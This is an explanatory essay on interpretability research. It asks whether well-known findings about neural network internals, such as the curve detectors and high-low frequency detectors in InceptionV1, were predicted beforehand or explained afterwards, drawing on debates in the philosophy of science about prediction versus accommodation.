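# Prediction and After-the-Fact Explanation in Interpretability Research

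## What interpretability researchers study

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. The finished network may classify photographs or write software very well while its makers have little idea how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. Prediction is part of the aim under that definition, so it is fair to ask how often the field has achieved it.

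### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is large. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations change with each new picture or sentence.

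If a layer has three neurons and an image gives them the activations 2, 0 and 1, those numbers define a point in three-dimensional space. A different image gives a different point. A direction in this space assigns a weight to each neuron. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives how far the point lies along the direction. For the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), that is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The direction (1, 0, 0) uses only the first neuron, so a single neuron is a special case of a direction. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so nobody can picture the space, but the arithmetic is the same.

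In the OpenAI essay *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge at a certain angle, and the distance along its direction measures how strongly the property is present. Weights connect features to form circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting circles by combining curve detectors.

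Researchers talk about directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle trait in common. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

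Researchers have never agreed on what a feature is. Sharkey and colleagues write that satisfying formal definitions are elusive. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count any geometric structure in activation space, whether a straight direction or a curved surface, as a feature if it predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept. They add that finding one such structure does not rule out others for the same concept. Most of the classic findings use a narrower definition, in which a feature is a direction.

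### Inside a transformer

Around 2021, much of this research moved from image classifiers to language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), written at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the description of a transformer's internals that most researchers now use.

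Each position in the text has its own vector, which at the start encodes only the token found there. Every layer adds something to that vector. At any depth, then, the vector is the sum of the original encoding and everything the earlier layers have contributed. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. If x is the stream before a standard layer, two additions follow in turn:

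x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position up to and including it, then scores each of these positions by the dot product of its key with the query. It turns the scores into proportions that sum to one and adds to the stream a mixture of the positions' "value" vectors in those proportions. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies, so researchers can analyse the two independently.

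The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It contains the transformer's neurons, in the sense described above, and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Because a transformer's output is a sum, researchers can study its terms one by one. A model with no layers can predict the next token only from the present one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full-sized transformer still has this direct path, as one term among many. To make the analysis manageable, Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, had 96 layers with both attention and MLPs. They called the missing MLPs a major weakness of their work. Showing that a result from a toy model also holds in a large one requires separate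 evidence.

### Training loss

The training loss measures how wrong a network is on its training data. For a language model, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss.

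Researchers plot the loss against the number of training steps. The curve usually falls steeply and then flattens out. They often draw a second curve for examples held back from training, which shows whether the network has learned something general or only memorised. The field's best-known findings often involve one of two departures from the usual smooth shape. The loss may drop suddenly, which suggests that the network has just acquired some ability, or the network may do well on its training examples but badly on the held-back ones for a long stretch.

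### Three ways to test a claim

Sharkey and colleagues insist that a claim about the inside of a network, such as "this neuron detects curves," is a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Researchers have three main ways to test such claims.

Interpretability researchers can read a network's weights. Olah and colleagues examined the weights connecting simpler curve detectors in InceptionV1 to a more sophisticated one, and found that the strong positive weights were arranged in the shape of the curve. They then set weights by hand according to their account of the mechanism, and the resulting artificial detectors behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for their account, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

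Researchers can probe a layer's activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them. If the probe can recover the length of a sentence, for example, the layer holds information about length, but the network may not use that information. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary and factions, recall that many early probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones because the experiments lacked proper baselines.

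Researchers can also intervene on a network. In ablation, they delete a component's output, often by setting it to zero, and observe what the network can no longer do. In patching, they replace the output with the value it takes on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the copied component matters for telling the two countries apart. Intervention comes closest to showing cause and effect, but it can miss parts of the network that contribute to the answer. Swapping Italy and France doesn't reveal the parts that establish that the answer should be a city, because both prompts call for one. Some interventions also push a network into states it never enters in normal use, where its behaviour can be misleading.

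### One label, before and after

Researchers usually form hypotheses about a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this procedure at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, wrote a short explanation for each neuron in the much older GPT-2, based on text that activated the neuron. It labeled one neuron "days of the week".

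Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated such labels as predictions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. If the label was right, the neuron should fire on every day of the week and on nothing else. It fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across 300 explanations that had scored highly in the original work, neurons fired on average in 64 per cent of the cases where the label implied they should, and the labels covered only half of the cases in which the neurons fired.

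Suppose somebody had proposed the label "days of the week" before anyone had looked at what the neuron responded to. The neuron's response to "Wednesday" would then have been a striking success, and its lack of response to "Thursday" a partial failure. In fact, researchers wrote the label to fit examples of the neuron firing, so its fit with those examples is weak evidence for it, and only new words could test it. The two cases differ only in whether the label came before or after the observations. For every well-known finding about the inside of neural networks, one can likewise ask what researchers predicted beforehand, what they explained only afterwards, and how their predictions turned out.

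### A young science without agreed standards

Research papers do not always make clear whether an explanation came before or after the results. Sharkey and colleagues concede that interpretability researchers have often confused hypotheses with conclusions, partly because the field has had no common standard for judging its results.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues found Thomas Kuhn's account of fields that do not yet have a paradigm "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability. Kuhn, a historian of science, held that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and standards, and that researchers without one struggle to be productive. Interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to evaluate their findings. Some wanted benchmarks, and others experiments with human users. Olah and colleagues preferred to treat interpretability as a natural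 science, studying a network much as a biologist studies an organism and making falsifiable claims about it. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

The same essay also defends looser, qualitative work. The discovery of cells under the microscope was a qualitative result, and it changed biology. Olah and Jermyn developed this defence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that in a young field, the most reliable sign of a real finding is often a pattern too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, and they describe it as a pattern that nobody predicted. This is a reasonable standard for discoveries, but it doesn't give similar support to the explanation that a researcher then attaches to the pattern. Olah and Jermyn grant that one could argue over the interpretation of their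 own example, the curve detectors' weights.

Researchers disagree even about the field's name. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most for an image classifier's decision. They find four meanings in use today. The strictest covers only work that uncovers causal mechanisms, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to the work of one particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through worries about the dangers of AI, or to interpretability research as a whole. This dispute affects any attempt to establish who made a claim first. Researchers in natural language processing had been probing networks and analysing single neurons for years before the newer community turned to language models, so a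 finding that surprises one group may be familiar to the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe document complaints that the newcomers were rediscovering old results.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, rejects the field's description of itself as pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense. In his view, it inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units. He accepts that someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning could fairly reach the opposite conclusion, so the disagreement is mostly about which field interpretability descends from. Sharkey thinks the field has entered a crisis, with no satisfactory definition of a feature. One of the inherited standards he lists is lenient, since it can be enough to show that a neuron appears to take part in some interesting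 representation.

Researchers are still negotiating standards in 2026. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims as a starting point, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for common guidelines. An annotation study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the strength of the claims in interpretability papers with the kind of evidence behind them. The claim went further than the evidence in 53.5 per cent of cases, for example when a causal claim rested on a correlation. The annotators counted hedged claims as if they were unhedged, so the figure reflects what a hasty reader would conclude more than what the researchers believed. Excluding cases that depended only on conventional phrasing lowered the figure to 47.0 per cent.

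## Why it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from a result that its author predicted than from one that its author already knew. Predictivists think it does. They contrast predictions with accommodations, in which a theory fits facts that its author used to build it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that luck could not explain how a theory came to foretell something surprising, so any theory that managed it had to be true. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them much weight.

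### Risky predictions

Karl Popper, the most famous champion of prediction, wanted to know what separates science from pseudoscience. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that no human behaviour could count against such a theory. For example, Adler could say that a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who gave his life trying to save the child needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue.

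Einstein took a risk when he predicted from his theory of gravitation that starlight bends as it passes the Sun. People would not otherwise have expected this, and observations from Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse expedition could have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that somebody ignorant of the theory would have expected to fail. He also described the soothsayer's trick of making predictions so vague that they can hardly go wrong.

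Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard over a longer period. Scientists routinely protect the central claims of a research programme by adjusting the assumptions around them, and Lakatos accepted this as long as each adjustment led them to predict some new fact. If the adjustments only accounted for results that didn't fit, he counted the programme as pseudoscientific.

### What counts as new

Popper and Lakatos had in mind temporal novelty, where nobody yet knows the fact when the theorist constructs the theory. The standard counterexample is the orbit of Mercury. The point at which the planet passes closest to the Sun slowly shifts, and astronomers knew this well before Einstein explained it. John Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, argues that the shift is still strong evidence for general relativity because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Philosophers call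 such evidence use-novel. Most now prefer this definition of novelty to the temporal one, but Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that while it is fairly easy to find out when a scientist made a prediction, it is much harder to find out which facts she relied on in forming her theory.

Worrall's explanation of why use matters turns on free parameters, the quantities that a general theory leaves open. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the light through two slits a distance d apart onto a screen at distance D, measure the distance X from the central bright fringe to the next one, and calculate the wavelength λ:

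λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Slits 0.1 millimetres apart, a screen one metre away and a fringe distance of 5.9 millimetres give a wavelength of about 590 nanometres. If light is a wave, the measurement is excellent evidence for that figure, which Worrall calls conditional support. But the measurement is no evidence that light is a wave, because a different fringe distance would have given a different wavelength.

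Creationists can fit the fossil record in the same way, by supposing that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them. Worrall grants that the fossils then support that version of creationism, but only for someone who already accepts creationism in general. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier also worked backwards from awkward data when they proposed an unknown planet to explain the irregular orbit of Uranus. Unlike the creationists' adjustment, theirs had a consequence that other people could check, and observers found the planet, Neptune.

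Deborah Mayo argues that evidence used to build a theory can still support it, which some philosophers have denied. Her example is a teacher who averages her students' test scores and gets 1121. The scores support that conclusion as well as any further test could, even though the teacher used them to reach it. Although any set of scores would have given her some average, a false average would not have fitted these scores. By Mayo's standard, evidence that fits a theory supports it poorly when the researcher could easily have made a false theory fit.

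### Overfitting

Accommodation often makes such a fit easy to achieve. Measurements contain errors as well as patterns, so a curve that passes through every point on a graph fits the errors too, and will usually miss the next few points. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the scientist fails to guard against such overfitting. They imagine a scientist, Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on the first part of a data set and then predicts the rest accurately, and another, Annie Accommodator, who sees all the data before she begins. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, whereas Annie has no comparable evidence, even though she may not have overfitted either.

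Statisticians sometimes have a more direct check. Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit to the old data and its number of adjustable parameters, k:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Models can be scored by taking the log-probability each gives the data and subtracting its number of parameters. A model with two parameters and a log-probability of −40 scores −42. A model with ten parameters fits better, at −36, but scores −46, so the simpler model should predict better. According to Hitchcock and Sober, once we can calculate such scores for both theories, it no longer matters who predicted the data and who accommodated them. The history matters when we don't know enough about the theories or the methods behind them to compare them this way.

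A verbal account of what a circuit does has no obvious number of parameters, so readers of interpretability research usually can't judge its simplicity by counting them. A model that fits its data very closely can also still predict well. In benign overfitting, a neural network fits noisy training data exactly and still does well on new examples. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to generalise better. Benign overfitting is also a reason to trust a test on new cases over a judgement of simplicity.

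### Prediction as a sign of something else

Hitchcock and Sober defend a form of weak predictivism, which holds that a successful prediction matters because it is a sign of some other merit in the theory or in how its author reached it. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that strong predictivism gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis originated, an importance that standard accounts of evidence do not recognise.

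Weak predictivists, who think successful prediction matters only as a sign of some other merit, disagree about what that merit is. Patrick Maher imagined a man who watches 99 tosses of a coin, reports the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another man predicts all hundred results before the first toss, and his first 99 predictions are correct. Most people would trust only the second man about the last toss. Maher argued that a person who predicts 99 tosses correctly almost certainly has a reliable method, since the probability of doing so by luck is one in 2⁹⁹.

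Marc Lange answered with a variation in which the 99 results alternate between tails and heads. In this case we trust both men about the hundredth toss, because anyone can see a pattern that connects it to the others. Lange concluded that we distrusted the original recitation because it seemed arbitrary. His argument helps explain why Olah and Jermyn could defend discoveries that nobody predicted, provided the pattern was too intricate to be noise.

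Peter Lipton explains why the order matters by pointing to fudging. A scientist who must account for an awkward fact may accept a strained explanation without noticing the strain, so her colleagues can take it as a warning that she fitted her theory to a known fact. Douglas and Magnus think prediction can be a sign that a theory has several merits at once, and that this sign is useful because working scientists never have a complete view of their own theories.

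### The case against predictivism

The opposing case starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. It depends only on the content of the hypothesis and the evidence, so it is the same whichever came first. For example, the shift in Mercury's orbit follows from general relativity whether astronomers measured it before or after Einstein proposed the theory.

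Bayesians have a problem with old evidence. Once we are certain of some evidence E, P(E) equals 1 and Bayes' theorem leaves the probability of a hypothesis H unchanged, which implies that known facts can never support a new theory. Colin Howson proposes using the probabilities a person would have had without knowing E. Worrall finds it very hard to make coherent sense of that imaginary state of knowledge.

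In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary." He argued that people believe in it because a hypothesis that someone proposes before seeing the data is usually based on earlier knowledge, and so starts with a higher prior probability, P(H). If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first adds no support.

Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation can have an advantage of its own. A scientist who has committed herself to a hypothesis has a motive to invent data or leave out unwelcome measurements, and she may see what she hopes to see. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of N-rays, which do not exist, and more than forty of his compatriots reported reproducing his observations. A scientist who does not yet have a hypothesis lacks this motive, since she can fit the hypothesis to whatever data she gets.

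Suppose a hypothesis is 80 per cent probable if the reported data are accurate and 20 per cent probable if they are not. A reader who is 95 per cent sure of the data should give the hypothesis a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77 per cent. If the reader is only 85 per cent sure, the figure falls to 71 per cent. Prediction may have other advantages in the same case, so Dellsén does not conclude that accommodation is better overall. The advantage of accommodation almost vanishes for people who gathered the data themselves, and is small where others can easily check the results. Many interpretability experiments use models that anyone can download, so the argument is weaker for them than for experiments on a company's unreleased systems.

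Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, concludes that novel prediction offers at best a modest advantage in limited circumstances. He would judge a theory by how true, specific and wide-ranging its consequences are, regardless of when people learned the facts. Critics of predictivism have the stronger case that timing does not matter in itself. Weak predictivism still holds, however, because a reader who cannot inspect how a researcher arrived at a theory still learns something from knowing whether the theory or the evidence came first.

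### Twenty stories and one coincidence

Suppose a researcher sees a coincidence inside a network, and any false story about its cause has a 5 per cent chance of fitting it anyway. If she names a single story in advance and the story is false, it will fit 5 per cent of the time. If she tries 20 false stories, and their chances are independent, all of them fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The probability that at least one fits is therefore

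1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

She has a 64 per cent chance of finding a story that fits even though every story on her list is false.

Bayes' theorem shows how this misleads a reader. Suppose that a true story always fits and that the single story had a 10 per cent chance of being true beforehand. A fit is 20 times likelier if the story is true than if it is false, so it raises the odds from 1 to 9 up to 20 to 9, and the probability to 69 per cent. Now suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the 20 stories is true, divided equally among them, so that each starts at 0.5 per cent. If exactly one story fits, its probability rises only to 10 per cent, even though the fit is again about 20 times likelier if that story is true.

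The calculation is the same whether she wrote the 20 stories before or after seeing the coincidence, so the Bayesians are right that the date alone doesn't change the strength of the evidence. The number of stories does, and a published paper may mention only the one that fitted. A reader who thinks it was the only candidate will be 69 per cent confident when 10 per cent would be right. A dated forecast helps prevent this error by showing that the researcher chose her story before she could know which one would fit. It helps less if twenty people publish different forecasts and everyone remembers only the one that came true, or if researchers never publish their failures.

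This is an old problem in statistics. In 1959 Leslie Kish described a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance.

### Hindsight and preregistration

Researchers can mislead themselves in this way without being dishonest. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers he had told of a particular outcome rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

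In 1998 the social psychologist Norbert Kerr described a related practice in scientific papers, which he called HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher who does this forms a hypothesis after seeing the results but presents it as if she had held it from the start. Readers then mistake an accommodation for a prediction, and they cannot tell how many other hypotheses she considered.

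The main remedy is preregistration, which is standard in clinical trials and has become common in psychology. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan stating their hypothesis, measurements and planned analysis. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the study whatever it finds. Researchers can still explore the data, but readers can see which analyses they had planned.

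Machine learning researchers have long used held-back test sets as a partial substitute for preregistration. A model's performance on a test set is a test of prediction as long as nobody has used that set to tune the model. A good score is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether the researchers' explanation of its success is correct. Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, tried preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted proposals without results, and reviewers assessed the ideas and planned experiments before the authors carried them out. The main conferences continued to review finished papers. Many machine learning experiments are quick to run, so researchers can easily look at the results before writing the plan. However, some interpretability researchers now set numerical thresholds before they run a test.

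### Five grades for a claim

Few of the best-known claims in interpretability have a preregistered plan, so this report must rely on the public record for their history. The grades below describe how a claim related to the evidence.

| Grade | Definition | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A claim that someone stated publicly before anyone had made the observation that bears on it | It may have been vague, or so safe that everyone expected it |
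| In-paper test | A consequence that authors drew from a theory and tested in the same publication | The order of events rests on the authors' word |
| Accommodation | A theory's fit with facts that its authors already knew and used in building it | Other theories might have fitted equally well |
| Unforeseen finding | An observation that no stated theory had led anyone to expect | The observation may be solid while its explanation is not |
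| Failed forecast | A forecast or in-paper test that the evidence contradicted, wholly or in part | The fault may lie in a side assumption |

Each claim gets its own grade because one phenomenon often involves several claims that deserve different grades. Astronomers accommodated the orbit of Uranus within Newton's theory by proposing an extra planet, and the existence of that planet, Neptune, was then a successful forecast. The neuron label "days of the week" also needs two grades. Its fit with the examples that GPT-4 had seen is an accommodation, while its implication for "Thursday", which Huang and colleagues tested once the label was public, is a failed forecast.

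Facts that the theorist knew but did not use, like the shift in Mercury's orbit, are harder to classify. Douglas and Magnus suggest that when we cannot tell whether a scientist used a known result, we can presume that she did and treat it as an accommodation, which still gives her theory some support. The same presumption is sensible in interpretability, where researchers often look at many networks before they write anything down.

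A dated public post is the best evidence that a forecast came before the result, especially if there is an archived copy, since authors can edit a web page later. Preprint servers keep successive versions of a paper, so readers can check whether a prediction was in the first version or appeared only after the result. But a date doesn't prove that the forecaster hadn't already seen the evidence. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it and then publicly predicts the same result. They think such deception is rare, but a forecast is more trustworthy when a different group makes the observation.

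A researcher's memory of having expected a result is weaker evidence than a document from the time, because hindsight bias affects honest people too. The claim needs such a document to support it. An admission of surprise is more credible, since it earns the researcher no credit for foresight.

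## Early vision research: expected and unexpected neurons

In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks. Two concerned features, which they described as directions, and circuits. The third, which they called universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They described all three as speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

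### What the researchers had already seen

Most of the evidence for the three claims predates them. In 2018 Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights, and by 2020 the team had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. The claim about features summarises what they found, so it accounts for those neurons after the fact rather than predicting them. The team also acknowledged that other researchers had made similar claims about features and universality.

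The team had expected the connections between neurons to be messy, but found orderly circuits. One circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 recognises dog heads along two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to both. The network could have used a cruder method, such as checking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that it did not. They also had not foreseen the neurons combining cars and dogs that suggested superposition.

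Universality went furthest beyond the evidence, because it was also a prediction about networks nobody had yet examined. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of a vision network learns to detect stripes at particular angles and spacings, and earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in separately trained networks. But correlated neurons can represent different things. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector will often fire on the same pictures. Olah and colleagues had seen a couple of simple features recur in several network designs, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

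### Curve detectors

A curve detector is a neuron that fires when a curved line or boundary at a certain angle appears in its part of the picture. They come in families whose members respond to the same curve at different angles. Researchers had good reason to expect curve detectors. Schubert, Voss and colleagues point out in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) that biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. When *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) reported that units in an artificial network were selective for curvature, a reviewer called the results unsurprising and consistent with "an enormous amount of prior data".

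It was less certain that the neurons in InceptionV1 detected curves rather than something that often accompanies them. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons did detect curves. Some of the arguments describe the neurons after the fact, while others are tests that the label "curve detector" could have failed.

| Argument | What the researchers did | Could the label have failed? |
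|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjusted an image until the neuron fired strongly, which produced curves | Hardly, since a different image would have suggested a different label |
| Dataset examples | Collected the photographs that made the neuron fire | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with various angles, curvatures and backgrounds, as well as straight lines and corners | Yes |
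| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs to see whether one neuron stopped firing as the next in the family started | Yes |
| Implementation | Read a method for detecting curves off the incoming weights | Partly, since the weights might have made no sense, but the reading came after seeing them |
| Use | Looked at which later neurons use the curve detectors, and found detectors for circles and spirals | Partly, since many shapes contain curves |
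| Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights by hand according to their account of the mechanism | Yes |

The synthetic images were a clear test of whether the neurons responded to curves themselves or to something else, such as a texture common on round objects. Drawings of plain curves, which lack such a texture, excited the neurons, but only near the expected angle. Straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. They thought such criticism made their work much stronger.

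The handwritten circuit tested the researchers' account of the mechanism. *Curve Circuits* (2021) found that the artificial neurons matched the originals on synthetic curves across a range of radii and angles. The method the researchers read off the weights is therefore enough to detect curves, though the smaller weights they left unexplained may still have some effect. The synthetic images and the handwritten circuit were both successful tests within the paper.

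Two further claims about the family went beyond these tests. Olah and colleagues accepted that their arguments did not rule out a rare second kind of image that also excites the neurons, but the follow-up article *Curve Detectors* asserted that the neurons have no meaningful secondary function. A single clear counterexample would refute that claim. Olah and colleagues also wrote that the family covers the full range of angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which search for directions instead of single neurons, and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones, so the family of neurons was less complete than the 2020 description suggests.

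### High-low frequency detectors

While cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1, researchers found 15 high-low frequency detectors, which are neurons that fire when a fine pattern lies on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies, so a patch of grass has a high frequency and a clear sky has a low one. Schubert and colleagues write that they would not have expected such a feature beforehand. Olah and colleagues recall that the neurons confused them at first but seemed simple and elegant in retrospect.

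Once they had the label, the researchers could test it much as they had tested curve detectors. Schubert and colleagues drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

They also asked how the network builds these detectors. It could combine earlier neurons that already respond to a particular angle, or it could place neurons that respond to fine textures on one side and those that respond to coarse textures on the other. The weights supported the second method, since the same two groups of earlier neurons fed all the detectors in different arrangements. The paper then reports another test that could have failed. The researchers showed the network images with only one frequency each, and one group responded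 to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of the image's rotation.

The researchers came up with their explanation of what the detectors are for mainly after the fact. In a photograph, a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background, so a change in frequency can help locate the object's edge. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. The others have different functions, and the detectors can also fire where there is no boundary between objects.

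Schubert and colleagues found similar families in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all about 30 per cent of the way through the network. They expected networks trained on most practical datasets to contain such families. A feature that surprised its discoverers but appears in several networks is probably not an accident of one training run.

### A forecast about brains

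Olah and colleagues also raised the possibility that researchers could use artificial networks to predict features that neuroscientists did not yet know about but could then find in brains. They noted that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate, and wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. In January 2021, Schubert and colleagues suggested more loosely that frequency detection might be common in both natural and artificial vision.

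This is a cautious forecast. It did not specify an animal, a part of the brain or how close a match would have to be. But it singled out one feature in print, so the researchers could not have picked the best match from a long list after seeing the biological results.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported neurons in mice that resemble these detectors. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. They trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to find the image that should excite the neuron most. They then designed 20 more images for each neuron, as different from one another as possible, that should each produce at least 85 per cent of that maximum response.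 When the same mice saw these images, the neurons' responses averaged 75 per cent of their response to the best image.

The designed images showed that many neurons divide their part of the visual field into two areas. In one area the neuron responds strongly only to a fixed pattern, while in the other it responds to a certain texture even when the texture shifts. The researchers used this description to build new images and test it. Images with one fixed and one shifting area produced 86 per cent of the response to the earlier designed images. Images in which the texture could shift everywhere produced only 31 per cent.

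For about three-quarters of the neurons, the shifting area contained finer detail than the fixed one. Ding and colleagues also took the outlines of birds in photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes. The image that most excited the neuron contained a boundary for 99.1 per cent of the neurons, and for 39.2 per cent the two sides of that boundary differed only in spatial frequency. The researchers ran this experiment on their predictive network, not on the mice, so it is weaker evidence than the direct recordings.

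### Whether the mouse study was a test

The mouse researchers describe their study as a data-driven search for the kinds of image change a neuron tolerates, and they did not set out to test the forecast. An early conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022), reported neurons that tolerate shifts within part of their visual field, but mentioned neither frequency contrast nor artificial detectors. A version of the full paper, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), noted a "striking resemblance" to the detectors that Schubert and colleagues had described. In the 2026 version, the comparison appears in the discussion of the results and not among the study's aims.

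The two teams did have one link, Sophia Sanborn. Olah and colleagues had thanked her for engaging with possible connections between their work and neuroscience. She is not an author of the 2023 preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues, but she is an author of the 2025 version, which credits her with obtaining funding and editing, not with conceiving the study.

The mouse team was looking for something else and had little motive to see high-low frequency detectors in their data, which strengthens the case for the forecast. But nobody had set a standard for a match, so someone had to judge the resemblance afterwards, and it is only partial. High-low frequency detectors are defined by a contrast in frequency, while the mouse neurons are distinctive mainly because they tolerate shifts in one area of their receptive field but not in the other. The two areas also tend to differ in frequency. Ding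 and colleagues conclude only that biological and artificial vision may share this feature.

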